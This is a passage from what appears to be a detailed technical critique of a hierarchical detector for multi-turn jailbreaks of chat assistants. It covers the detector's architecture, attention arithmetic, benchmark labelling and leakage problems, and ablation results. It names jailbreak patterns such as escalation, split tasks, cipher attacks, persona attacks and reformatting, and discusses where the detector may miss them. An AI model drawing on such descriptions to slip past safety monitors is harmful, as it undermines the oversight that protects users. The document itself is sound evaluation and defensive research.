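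Attention pooling scores each vector without comparing it with the others. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) identifies this as the method's main limitation and adds self-attention before the pooling step to address it. The detector also applies self-attention before pooling. If it pooled the raw turn summaries, it could find the most suspicious message, but it couldn't give a message more weight based on what another message said.

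A final layer and a softmax then turn $v$ into $p(C)$, the probability of a jailbreak, which the detector compares with the threshold $\tau$.

In the image tasks that Ilse and colleagues studied, high pooling weights helped locate the parts of an image that mattered. The weights are harder to interpret in this detector, because the vector at position 9 has already absorbed information from the other turns four times. A high weight there could mean that message 9 is suspicious, or only that its vector has collected evidence from other messages. A human reviewer could use the weights to decide which messages to read first, but not as verdicts on individual messages.

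### Learning from a label on the whole conversation

The training data give each conversation one label, $y = 1$ for a jailbreak and $y = 0$ for safe. The natural loss for such data, and the one the design implies, is the cross-entropy of the conversation's label,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,y \log p(C) - (1-y)\log(1 - p(C)).$$

The loss is about 0.11 when the detector assigns a jailbreak a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 when it assigns 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the steps.

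Hu and colleagues train in two stages. For the first two passes over the data, they freeze the turn encoder and train only the conversation module, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. For the next four passes, they train both together, keeping the module's rate the same and setting the encoder's to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 20 times smaller. A common reason for freezing the encoder at first is that a new module starts with random parameters, so the early corrections to the encoder would be mostly noise and could damage what it learned from its billion text pairs. Hu and colleagues report that joint training works better than keeping the encoder frozen throughout.

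Joint training matters for the bank conversation because a frozen encoder isn't trained to preserve details that become important only in light of other turns. When the two levels train together, an error in the final verdict changes how the encoder represents individual messages. The encoder can learn, for example, to make requests to remove a label or warning prominent in the summary, even though such requests are usually innocent. But it still processes one message at a time when it runs, so it has to learn general rules for what to keep.

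Nobody tells the network which turn made the conversation a jailbreak. The paper describes an optional remedy, an additional cross-entropy loss for each turn:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_t \mathcal{L}_t,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ penalises a wrong score for turn $t$ and $\lambda$ controls how much the turn scores count. Hu and colleagues leave it switched off in all their experiments.

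The difficulty with such a loss is finding the labels for the turns. Copying the conversation's label to every turn would teach the network that asking how banks write to customers is a jailbreak. Multiple-instance learning is the usual framework for this situation. It treats each example as a bag of instances in which only the bag has a label. Ilse and colleagues define the bag's label as

$$Y = \max_k y_k,$$

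so a bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, and the labels $y_k$ of the instances remain unknown during training. In their medical example, the bag is a tissue image, the instances are small patches of it, and one malignant patch makes the image positive.

Hu and colleagues' labelling rule is much like the one in multiple-instance learning, where a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is, because one harmful reply from the assistant makes a conversation a jailbreak. But Ilse and colleagues assume that the instances are unordered and independent, while the parts of a split task are dangerous only in combination. The detector also drops the final assistant turn when it runs. If that turn contained the only harmful reply, the conversation is still labelled positive, but its one positive instance is missing. A turn loss based on the maximum would then train the network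 to score some message as harmful even though it is harmless under the labelling rule. Such a loss could still help with sudden insertions, where one message is responsible for the jailbreak.

Training on the conversation label alone avoids teaching the network wrong labels for individual turns, but it also lets the network use any feature that happens to separate the two classes, such as length. The harmless conversations in the training data therefore include hard negatives that are long or grow steadily more complex.

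### Keeping only the latest 24 turns

The detector keeps only the most recent 24 turns of a conversation, which is about 12 exchanges. This is longer than the five-turn window that Albrethsen and colleagues gave to other guards. The test conversations have a median of 8 turns, so the limit rarely affects the reported results.

Keeping the end of the conversation makes sense for a detector that has to warn before the next reply. In gradual escalation, a sudden late insertion, or reformatting, the request that most needs checking comes near the end. But losing the opening turns can cause missed attacks if they contain the first part of a split task. It can also cause false alarms if they contain evidence of a legitimate purpose, such as the user running a fraud-prevention course.

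The 24-turn limit also means that a conversation's label may not match the turns the detector sees. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful reply at turn 6 of a 40-turn conversation and everything afterwards is harmless. The correct label is "jailbreak", but the detector sees only turns 17 to 40, so training on this example would teach it to flag harmless text. Such cases are probably rare, but an operator auditing old logs would want to score overlapping stretches of long conversations instead of only the last 24 turns.

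One advantage of a fixed limit of 24 turns and 256 tokens a turn is that the detector never has to spread its attention over more items than its design allowed for in training. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, trained a small attention model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item in sets of the size it had trained on, but its attention became close to uniform as the sets grew beyond that. They also prove that, for ordinary softmax without an additional temperature setting, if the logits (the attention scores before softmax) differ by at most $\delta$, then no item among $n$ can receive a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$.

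### An example of attention shares

Some arithmetic shows how the two levels can reduce dilution. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Hu and colleagues' model. Take 24 full turns, or 6,144 tokens, in which 20 tokens of one turn reveal the attack. Give these telling tokens an attention logit of 4 and the other 6,124 a logit of 0. In a flat softmax over the whole conversation, the telling tokens together receive

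$$\frac{20e^4}{20e^4 + 6124} \approx \frac{1092}{7216} \approx 15\%.$$

Inside their own turn, they compete with only 236 other tokens and receive

$$\frac{20e^4}{20e^4 + 236} \approx 82\%.$$

If the upper level then gives that turn a logit of 4 and the other 23 turns a logit of 0, the turn receives $e^4/(e^4+23) \approx 70\%$ of the weight. The telling tokens therefore receive $0.82 \times 0.70 \approx 58\%$ of the total weight, nearly four times their share in the flat softmax.

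A logit of 4 is a reasonable choice. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two sizes of Google's Gemma language model and measured the gap between the highest and lowest logit in each attention head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. By their bound, a head with a gap of 5.7 could give at most about 5% of its attention to any one of 6,144 tokens.

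Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, derive a related condition. To guarantee an item half of the attention among $n$ items, its logit must exceed all the others by at least $\log(n-1)$. This margin is 8.7 for 6,144 tokens, 5.5 for 256 tokens and 3.1 for 24 turns. The hierarchy replaces the selection among 6,144 tokens with two easier ones, among 256 tokens and among 24 turns. Giving an item half of the weight at each level would leave it with only a quarter overall. To keep half overall, each level has to give its item about 71%, which raises the required margins to 6.4 and 4.0.

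It helps to see exactly where the improvement comes from. Let $s_{t,i}$ be the logit of token $i$ in turn $t$, and let $S_t = \sum_i e^{s_{t,i}}$. The flat weight of a token can then be written as

$$\frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j S_j} = \frac{S_t}{\sum_j S_j} \times \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{S_t}.$$

The two designs differ only in the first factor, the weight of the turn, because the second factor, the token's share within its own turn, is the same in both. In a flat softmax, the token logits determine the turn's weight, which is 18% in the example. The hierarchy lets the network learn this weight separately, and raising it to 70% accounts for the whole gain. Training has to produce the higher weight. If the upper level gave the telling turn a logit below about 1.65, the turn's weight would fall below 18% and the hierarchy would do worse than the flat softmax.

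The example exaggerates the weakness of real flat models because it uses a single softmax. A flat transformer has many layers and can learn to collect the evidence from one message in a few tokens, then attend to those. With the logits fixed at 4 and 0, lengthening the text from 256 to 32,768 tokens would cut the telling tokens' share from 82% to 3%, a 25-fold drop. Over the same growth in length, the attention share that Chen and colleagues measured in real guards fell at most about fivefold. Their figure is an average over many heads and passages, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable, but real guards seem to make up for part of the dilution.

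The example also describes only the route through the turn summaries. Cross-attention covers all 6,144 tokens in one softmax, so it begins with the same 15% as a flat model. It can improve on that share because its query contains information about the whole conversation. If the query raised the logit of every token in the telling turn by a further 2.35, their share would again reach 58%. Cross-attention therefore depends on self-attention to find the right turn first.

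### When every turn is slightly suspicious

The gain above depends on one turn standing out. The next table uses the same logits but varies how many of the 24 turns contain 20 telling tokens.

| Turns with telling tokens | Share in a flat softmax | Share with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 58% |
| 4 | 42% | 75% |
| 12 | 69% | 81% |
| 24 | 82% | 82% |

The advantage shrinks as the evidence spreads across more turns, because the upper level has fewer irrelevant turns to filter out. When every turn contains telling tokens, both designs give each turn a weight of 1/24, and the two calculations become identical.

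In the last row, the telling tokens are still easy to notice. Gradual escalation is harder because the evidence is also faint. If every turn has 20 telling tokens with a logit of only 1, their share is

$$\frac{20e}{20e + 236} \approx 19\%$$

in both designs. More than four-fifths of the attention goes to ordinary text, and giving one turn more weight than another doesn't help, since none contains more evidence than the rest.

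The detector may still recognise such an attack through the relations between turns, for example if each request goes slightly further than the last. Attention shares don't measure how well it does this. A flat model that receives the whole conversation has an advantage because it can compare the words of turn 3 with those of turn 9 from its first layer. The hierarchical detector can compare them only after encoding each turn separately, when the summaries may already have lost a faint signal. Cross-attention can recover some of what was lost, provided that the token vectors still carry it and something in the summaries directs the query to the right tokens.

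## How accurate is the hierarchical detector?

Hu and colleagues tested their detector on 14,038 conversations. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. The strongest rival in the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. These gaps are far too large to be chance, so the detector is better than its rivals at this test. Its accuracy on conversations from elsewhere is much less certain, because of how Hu and colleagues assembled and labelled the data.

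### The training and test conversations

The training set has 98,626 conversations, of which 50,287 are safe and 48,339 are jailbreaks. The safe ones include dialogues from four public collections: UltraChat (machine-written), WildChat (real exchanges between users and ChatGPT), ShareGPT (conversations that users chose to share), and OASST2 (written by volunteers). Hu and colleagues also added hard negatives, which are safe conversations that are easy to mistake for jailbreaks. Some of these contain polite follow-up questions like those in many attacks.

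About half of the training jailbreaks (24,392) use a legitimising frame. Another 14,825 escalate, either from a harmless start or from a request that is already harmful, and 4,657 persist after a refusal. Rarer patterns are split tasks (2,095), sudden insertions (903) and reformatting attacks (253). The remaining 1,214 are mostly attempts to override the model's instructions.

The test set has 8,182 safe conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues generated 3,211 of the jailbreaks for the benchmark and took the other 2,645 from existing collections. The largest of these collections, which they call XGuard, supplied 1,003 conversations in which the attacker adopts a persona. Another 802 come from *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), in which users claim to be preventing someone else's crime, and 408 come from *SafeDialBench* (2025), for which annotators played the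 attacker in dialogues with language models.

| Label | Source | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | UltraChat | 2,937 |
| Safe | WildChat | 2,800 |
| Safe | ShareGPT and OASST2 | 928 |
| Safe | Generated hard negatives and security discussions | 1,246 |
| Safe | SafeMTData | 192 |
| Safe | Other | 79 |
| Jailbreak | Generated for the benchmark | 3,211 |
| Jailbreak | XGuard | 1,003 |
| Jailbreak | Red Queen | 802 |
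| Jailbreak | SafeDialBench | 408 |
| Jailbreak | Four smaller collections | 432 |

Few if any conversations in the outside collections show what a malicious user does unprompted, so the test is less realistic than Hu and colleagues argue. They say the collections contain attacks that people actually attempted against deployed systems. Researchers did run such attacks against real models, but Jiang and colleagues produced their collection by inserting 1,400 harmful actions into 40 scenarios written by a language model, and the SafeDialBench annotators worked to an assigned scenario and attack method.

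### Six untrained rivals

Hu and colleagues compare the detector with six set-ups built on general language models and describe no training for any of them. Three use Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The one they call "Concatenation" joins the most recent four turns and has the model classify the result. Its input is only about two exchanges, although the name suggests a flat classifier applied to the whole conversation.

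The other two Llama set-ups assess the full conversation on three questions: what the user really wants, how much harm the exchange could do, and whether it contains known jailbreak tactics. Each assessment produces a yes or a no. One set-up flags the conversation if any answer is yes, and the other requires at least two. The remaining comparison models are Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

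| Detector | Recall | Precision | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% | 0.514 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, any of three angles | 47.1% | 85.3% | 5.8% | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, two of three angles | 37.0% | 89.1% | 3.2% | 0.523 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 0.719 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 4.3% | 0.768 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% | 0.840 (printed as 0.869) |
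| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% | 0.939 |

The hierarchical detector missed about 465 jailbreak conversations and raised about 231 false alarms, while Opus 4.7 missed about 1,271 and raised about 475. The detector made fewer errors of both kinds, so its lead on this test doesn't depend on a lucky choice of threshold. Its precision does depend on the share of jailbreaks in the test set, which is 42%.

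The Llama results are hard to interpret. Requiring two of three angles used the whole conversation but gave almost the same recall and FPR as reading only the last four turns. The any-angle version's low recall is evidence that Llama 3.3 was a poor judge of these conversations with these instructions. Hu and colleagues take it as evidence that a turn-level classifier can't make up for a lack of conversation-level reasoning, but the any-angle version isn't a turn-level classifier, because it reads every turn together.

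None of the six is a flat classifier trained on the same data, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the hierarchy and how much from the nearly 100,000 training examples.

### The misprinted F1 score

The F1 score that Hu and colleagues print for Opus 4.7 doesn't follow from its recall and precision, which give

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.906 \times 0.783}{0.906 + 0.783} \approx 0.840.$$

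The other six rows match the formula to within rounding, and Opus's recall, precision and FPR are consistent with one another, so its F1 score is probably the only wrong number in that row.

The printed 0.869 is probably macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for each class. Opus scores 0.840 on the usual F1, which treats jailbreaks as the class to find, and about 0.898 when safe conversations are the class to find. The mean of these two scores is 0.869. Hu and colleagues use macro F1 elsewhere in the paper to compare versions of their own detector.

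If this is what happened, the mistake understates the detector's lead over Opus. The claimed lead is 0.07, but the actual lead is about 0.10 when both scores are ordinary F1, or 0.08 when both are macro F1 (0.949 against 0.869). No corrected version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### When the source gives away the label

Hu and colleagues list 24 sources for the test set, and each source contributes conversations with only one label. For example, all the WildChat conversations are safe, and all the Red Queen ones are jailbreaks. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by identifying each conversation's source, without detecting intent.

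Writing style is one way it could do this. The 3,211 jailbreaks generated for the benchmark are 55% of all the test jailbreaks, while the 1,246 generated safe conversations are only 15% of the safe ones. If the detector flagged everything that Hu and colleagues generated and nothing else, it would have a recall of 55% and an FPR of 15%. The real result is far better, so this cue alone can't explain it. UltraChat is also machine-written, so machine prose in itself doesn't mark a conversation as an attack. Still, a particular model following a fixed set of instructions tends to repeat itself, and a trained detector could combine many small patterns of repetition with real evidence of harm.

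Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the usual method of drawing training and test prompts from the same collections can inflate scores for detectors that read single prompts. He assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with the usual method, but 0.912 when tested on collections left out of training one at a time. Across the four models, the usual method overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

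The loss varied widely between collections. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, so a detector could use clues about the source as a shortcut. This is especially easy when every prompt in a collection has the same label, but such collections weren't the whole problem, since the gap was still 12.5 points on a group of collections that contained both harmful and harmless prompts.

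These numbers don't transfer directly to a detector that reads conversations and trains its own encoder. Fomin also works for Zenity, a security company, and his paper promotes this stricter kind of test. But the conditions that worried him are all present here, and Hu and colleagues report no test that leaves out a source.

The test includes 111 cipher attacks from TomGibbs, the collection that *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) introduced. TomGibbs also contains harmless cipher conversations, but Hu and colleagues list none among their safe test conversations. A detector could therefore take a shortcut within this one source and catch all 111 attacks by treating every cipher conversation as an attack. JDPI's test included the harmless ciphers, so the same shortcut would have produced false alarms there.

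The detector could also be using conversation length as a shortcut. The generated attacks with a sudden insertion run from 9 to 31 turns, while UltraChat dialogues have at most 14 turns and OASST2 dialogues at most 6. Hu and colleagues included 278 long hard negatives to control for this. They describe these conversations as having more than 20 turns but list a range that starts at 4, so fewer than 278 of them are long. *PsychoPass*, a different study of multi-turn attacks, found a smaller but consistent signal after removing a confound that appears to have been conversation length.

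Yan and colleagues used a stronger control when they tested their own detector. For each attack, they had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same subject with a similar number of turns, then regenerated it if any of three safety classifiers flagged a turn. This removes subject and length as easy cues but leaves style, because a system other than GPT-4o produced the attacks.

Some of the generated attacks could be matched even more closely. A reformatting attack could be paired with the same discussion followed by a harmless request, such as one to summarize it. The detector would have to use the request to tell the two apart.

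### How new the test conversations are

UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2 supplied 6,665 of the 8,182 safe test conversations (81%), and they also supplied safe conversations for training. Hu and colleagues describe their test as out-of-distribution, meaning that its conversations differ in kind from those in training, but this is mostly untrue of the safe conversations. The FPR of 2.8% therefore mainly measures performance on new examples from the same collections. This is still useful to an operator whose users behave like the people in WildChat, but it isn't evidence that the detector generalises to other users.

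For the jailbreaks, the overlap is harder to judge because Hu and colleagues describe the training examples by attack strategy and not by source. They do mention that their generators can draw on shared pools of starting material, which could put the same template in both sets. To prevent this, they removed any test conversation that matched a training conversation in one of five ways:

1. the whole conversation;
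2. an opening stretch of at least two turns;
3. a closing stretch of at least two turns;
4. the first user message;
5. the final user message.

The last two rules account for nearly all of the separation between training and test conversations. If user and assistant take turns, the first two turns include the first user message, and the last two include the final one. So the protocol ensures that no test conversation begins or ends with exactly the same user message as a training conversation.

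Exact matching removes copies but can leave close paraphrases in place. For the two message rules, Hu and colleagues compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from the text, and changing one word normally produces a completely different hash. Jiang and colleagues made the 56,000 items in Red Queen by inserting each of their harmful actions into each scenario, so two items can differ only in the action. If the action appears in both the first and the final user message, two such items would pass all five rules. It's unclear whether any Red Queen items were in the training set, but if they were, the test on the other Red Queen items would be very easy.

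The same construction makes the test set less varied than its size suggests. The 802 Red Queen conversations come from at most 40 scenarios, an average of at least 20 per scenario. A detector that recognises one conversation from a scenario will probably recognise the others.

There is some evidence on the other side, because the detector must have learned to catch many attacks of kinds that were rare in training. Reformatting attacks make up 0.5% of the training jailbreaks and 8% of the test jailbreaks, and sudden insertions go from about 2% to 12%. A detector that had learned only the common patterns would have had trouble with both groups. Together they contain 1,198 test conversations, and the detector missed only 465 jailbreaks in the whole test, so it caught at least 733 of the 1,198. But Hu and colleagues generated all the test conversations in these two groups, and may well have generated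 the corresponding training examples in the same way.

### Attempts and successes under one label

Several test sources fit badly with the training rule, under which only a successful attack counts as a jailbreak.

Red Queen is a collection of attempted jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues gave each model a complete scripted scenario and judged only the reply it then wrote. The multi-turn attacks succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o and 20% of the time against Llama 3 8B, so whether an item is a successful jailbreak depends on which model answers it. Hu and colleagues label all 802 items as jailbreaks. They may have collected new replies and kept only the successes, but they don't describe doing so.

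Hu and colleagues seem to cite the wrong source for their XGuard conversations. They cite *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025), but that dataset has no conversations of 4 to 14 turns. It contains 3,840 individual prompts about extremist content, built by combining items such as a type of post, a speaker and a theme. The description fits XGuard-Train much better, a collection of about 30,000 conversations from *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). To generate them, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues had one language model plan attacks around invented personas and another carry them out. In their main experiments, an attack could last at most seven exchanges, or 14 messages, the same maximum as in Hu and colleagues' table.

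Rahman and colleagues made XGuard-Train to teach models to refuse such attacks, and they replaced harmful replies with refusals. If these 1,003 conversations really came from XGuard-Train and Hu and colleagues did not restore the harmful replies, the conversations would be safe under the training rule, yet they count as jailbreaks in the test.

The opposite may have happened with SafeMTData, which supplies 192 of the safe conversations. Hu and colleagues describe these as discussions of sensitive subjects by users with harmless intentions, but *X-Boundary* (2025) describes SafeMTData as harmful multi-turn queries with refusals. Hu and colleagues may have selected or rewritten a harmless part of it. If they didn't, the benchmark labels attacks that end in refusal as jailbreaks in one collection and as safe in another. A detector could then classify both groups correctly by recognising which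 collection a conversation came from, but not by judging its intent or outcome.

The generated reformatting attacks end with the user's harmful demand, and the detector's input never includes a reply to it. For these 469 conversations, the test in effect measures whether the detector can recognise a harmful request.

That may suit most operators, but the headline recall mixes attempted and successful jailbreaks in unknown proportions, so it doesn't measure how well the detector catches either kind.

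### The comparison with untrained judges

The uncertainty about labels affects the comparison models more than the detector. A trained detector learns the labelling conventions of its data, including the odd ones, whereas a zero-shot judge has only the definition in its instructions. If Claude Opus 4.7 labelled an attack safe because the assistant had refused it, it would be applying the success rule correctly, but the benchmark might count its answer as a miss.

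Opus missed about 806 more jailbreaks than the hierarchical detector. XGuard and Red Queen, whose labels are the most doubtful, together contain 1,805 conversations, so disagreement about what counts as a jailbreak could explain the entire gap in recall, although nothing shows that it does. It could also explain none of the gap, if Opus was looking for any jailbreak attempt and failed to notice the ones it missed.

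The wording of a judge's instructions can also have a large effect. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four differently worded instructions for detecting malicious commands hidden in documents. It caught 11% of them with one wording and 93% with another, while the FPR went from 1.4% to 18.9%. Claude models are far more capable and may be less sensitive to wording, and detecting hidden commands is a different task. Still, a single result from a zero-shot judge shows only how that model did with those instructions.

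Recall rises from 59.1% for Sonnet 4 to 66.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 78.3% for Opus 4.7, but FPR also rises, from 3.8% to 4.3% to 5.8%, so some of the improvement in recall may come from flagging more conversations overall. The detector's lower FPR is perhaps the more convincing part of the comparison, since calling an ordinary UltraChat or WildChat conversation safe doesn't require knowing whether failed attacks count. Even so, the detector had the advantage of training on thousands of conversations from the same collections.

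A fairer test would give the judge the exact labelling rule and a few labelled examples, then have people check a sample of the disagreements. Hu and colleagues also compared their detector with a version that averages the turn summaries. Both versions learned from the same labels, so this comparison avoids the problem of definitions.

### What one average can hide

Hu and colleagues report one set of scores for the whole test and don't break them down by source, language or conversation length. The overall scores put some limits on what the separate results could be.

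Even if all 465 misses were among the 2,645 jailbreaks from outside collections, the detector's recall there would be 82.4%, so it can't have succeeded on the generated attacks alone. But the overall recall doesn't rule out near-total failure on a particular attack pattern. The test includes 469 reformatting attacks, and the detector could have missed all but four of them with the same overall recall if it caught everything else, though this is unlikely.

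False alarms are similarly uncertain. If all 231 came from the 1,246 generated safe conversations, the FPR would be 18.5% for that group and zero for the other safe conversations. An operator who serves security researchers or fraud trainers would care a lot about the difference between 18.5% and 2.8%.

The test contains very little task splitting, the pattern that most clearly requires a detector to combine messages. Only two sources appear to contain it, the 111 cipher attacks and 94 conversations that break a harmful request into several steps. Together they make up 3.5% of the jailbreaks.

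The evidence about long conversations is also limited. The average conversation has 9.3 turns and about 1,960 tokens, which many current language models can process at once. Some of the generated conversations are much longer, up to 102 turns, but they aren't scored separately, so we can't tell whether accuracy drops as conversations get longer. There are also no separate results by language, although the turn encoder is multilingual and SafeDialBench exists in both English and Chinese.

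Hu and colleagues work for Zscaler, which has a commercial interest in the result because it markets detectors of this general kind to businesses (Zscaler, 2026). Independent replication would reduce this concern, but neither a replication nor released code seems to have appeared by December 2026. Hu and colleagues could answer several of the questions about their benchmark without a new experiment by publishing the detector's scores for each of the 24 sources.

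## Which parts of the model produce the gain?

Hu and colleagues also trained versions of their detector with parts removed. All versions used the same training data and test. One version has no cross-attention and works only from the turn summaries. Another has no self-attention, so the summaries can't exchange information directly. The simplest version replaces the whole conversation module with mean pooling. It averages the turn summaries and passes the result to a linear classifier.

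| Version | Recall | FPR | AUC | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.987 | 465 | 231 | 0.939 |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% | 0.980 | 541 | 416 | 0.917 |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% | 0.967 | 1,271 | 242 | 0.858 |
| Mean pooling | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.960 | 1,431 | 378 | 0.830 |

The last three columns follow from the published percentages.

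### What each removal takes away

Mean pooling takes away the most. If the linear classifier has weights $w$ and a constant $b$, then

$$w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t g_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(w^\top g_t + b\big),$$

so this version scores each turn alone and averages the scores. It ignores the order of the turns, and harmless turns can cancel out a harmful one. If eight turns score −2 each, a ninth has to score above 16 before the average becomes positive. The version still caught three-quarters of the jailbreaks without relating any turn to another, which is a lot for a task that supposedly requires reasoning across turns. Either many of the test's attacks contain several turns that look suspicious by themselves, or their style gives them away.

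Self-attention accounts for most of the additional recall. Without cross-attention, the upper level can't check the exact wording, so it could mistake a trainer asking for harmless edits for a fraudster. The errors are consistent with this, since the version without cross-attention missed only 76 more attacks than the full model but raised 185 more false alarms. Hu and colleagues plausibly attribute the false alarms to harmless instructional conversations, but they don't break them down by type.

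The version with only cross-attention can still connect turns indirectly, because each turn's query can attend to the words of every other turn. But it lacks the step that helps each query find the right turn. It misses 806 more attacks than the full model, with a similar FPR.

Self-attention and cross-attention seem to make fairly separate contributions, although Hu and colleagues describe the combination as a synergy. Self-attention adds 2.0 points of AUC with or without cross-attention, and cross-attention adds 0.6 or 0.7. For recall, the combined gain over mean pooling (16.5 points) is slightly smaller than the sum of the two separate gains (17.9). Only the FPR improves by more than the sum of its separate gains.

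Besides attention, mean pooling removes the position and role vectors, the feed-forward networks and the attentive pooling step. Hu and colleagues didn't test any of these separately. They also don't say whether they fine-tuned the turn encoder along with the mean-pooling classifier. If they left the encoder frozen, part of the gap comes from its training.

### Training or attention?

The mean-pooling model, a small encoder that averages its scores for separate messages, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest general model in the test. Its F1 score was 0.830, compared with a recalculated 0.840 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.768 for the best of the other five untrained set-ups. Hu and colleagues don't make this comparison.

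The most likely reason is the training data, which let the mean-pooling version learn the benchmark's labelling conventions and perhaps the kind of clues to a conversation's source that Fomin warns about. So training may explain much of the detector's lead over the weaker general models. For example, mean pooling accounts for about two-thirds of the lead over Llama 3.3's best set-up.

Training seems to have brought the simple version level with Opus, and the conversation module then added about 0.11. This gain is substantial, but some of it may come from conversation length rather than from recognising how turns relate. The module has a vector for each position, so it can use length as a signal, while an average contains no direct information about length.

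Classifiers can score well by relying on conversation length. *PsychoPass* trained simple classifiers to separate successful from failed attacks, using measurements of how each conversation moved through embedding space. Failed attacks ran for all eight permitted exchanges, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.991 even without the number of exchanges as an input, because the total distance travelled served as a proxy for it. When the researchers compared only the first six exchanges of conversations that had at least six, AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They recommend reporting results with and without this control.

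The attacks and harmless conversations in Hu and colleagues' data may differ less in length than that. The version with only cross-attention also has position information, yet its recall is only 2.7 points higher than with mean pooling, which is some evidence against length as the main explanation. Retraining the full model without position vectors would help settle this. Shuffling the turns of the test conversations would take less compute, and would test whether the detector uses their order, which ought to matter for gradual escalation.

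### One layer gives most of the improvement

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the conversation module.

| Layers | Recall | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 3.0% | 0.977 |
| 2 | 91.3% | 2.8% | 0.986 |
| 3 | 89.8% | 2.6% | 0.982 |
| 4 | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.987 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 2.9% | 0.984 |

One layer provides about 90% of the full model's improvement in recall over mean pooling. Hu and colleagues say that more layers help the detector follow a subtle escalation over several steps, and they describe the dip at three layers as an instability at intermediate depth. Chance is a simpler explanation for the dip, and perhaps for most of the differences between depths.

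The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies to model tests, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the full model's recall ($p = 0.921$, $n = 5{,}856$) is about 0.35 percentage points, and that of its FPR is about 0.18 points. If the errors of two versions were independent, the standard error of the difference in their recall would be about 0.5 points. The 1.7-point gap between one layer and four would then be hard to attribute to sampling, while the 0.8-point gap between two layers and four would be well within normal sampling variation. Comparing the versions' classifications of each conversation would be more precise, but Hu and colleagues publish only totals.

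The formula also assumes that the test conversations are unrelated, but many Red Queen conversations share a scenario. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated answers to the same item. Related conversations are a milder problem than repeated items. If the errors here did triple, the large drops in recall without self-attention would still be convincing, but the difference between one layer and four would not.

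Sampling error doesn't include the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, in one project, variance between training runs was roughly twice the variance from sampling. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five random seeds and found large differences on several standard language tasks. On one task, the variance in accuracy was 18.2, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Hu and colleagues' results are probably steadier because their training set is large, but they report no repeated runs.

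Recall across the five depths has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. This estimates the variation between runs if depth has no effect, and probably overestimates it otherwise. The 1.3 points of recall that cross-attention adds to self-attention could therefore easily be chance. Cross-attention's effect on false alarms looks more reliable, since the FPR stayed between 2.6% and 3.0% at every depth but rose to 5.1% without cross-attention.

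Hu and colleagues compared the depths on the same test set they used for their headline result. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate performance, because the best one is often partly due to luck. The average recall over the five depths is 91.0%, so the overstatement is probably about one percentage point, too little to affect the comparison with Opus.

### Sixteen times the attention at turn 21

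To see how the detector uses a conversation, Hu and colleagues measured how much attention weight the conversation token, which collects evidence for the verdict, gave to each turn. They used 500 jailbreaks and 500 safe conversations from the test set, all with at least four turns.

In self-attention, the first three turns of safe conversations received about 40% of the weight, while the weight in jailbreaks was spread more evenly. Turn 14 received 2.7 times as much weight in jailbreaks as in safe conversations, the highest ratio at any position. The differences in cross-attention were larger, with ratios of about 6 at turn 9, 11 at turn 15 and 16 at turn 21. The highest of these ratios were at odd-numbered turns, which the user normally writes. Hu and colleagues conclude that the detector has learned to recognise escalation by giving more weight to later user messages.

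But the same pattern could appear if fewer safe conversations reach the later turns. Let $\pi_J(t)$ and $\pi_S(t)$ be the shares of jailbreaks and safe conversations that have a turn $t$, and let $a_J(t)$ and $a_S(t)$ be the average attention to that turn among the conversations that have it. If the analysis counted missing turns as zero, the reported ratio is

$$R_t = \frac{\pi_J(t)}{\pi_S(t)} \times \frac{a_J(t)}{a_S(t)}.$$

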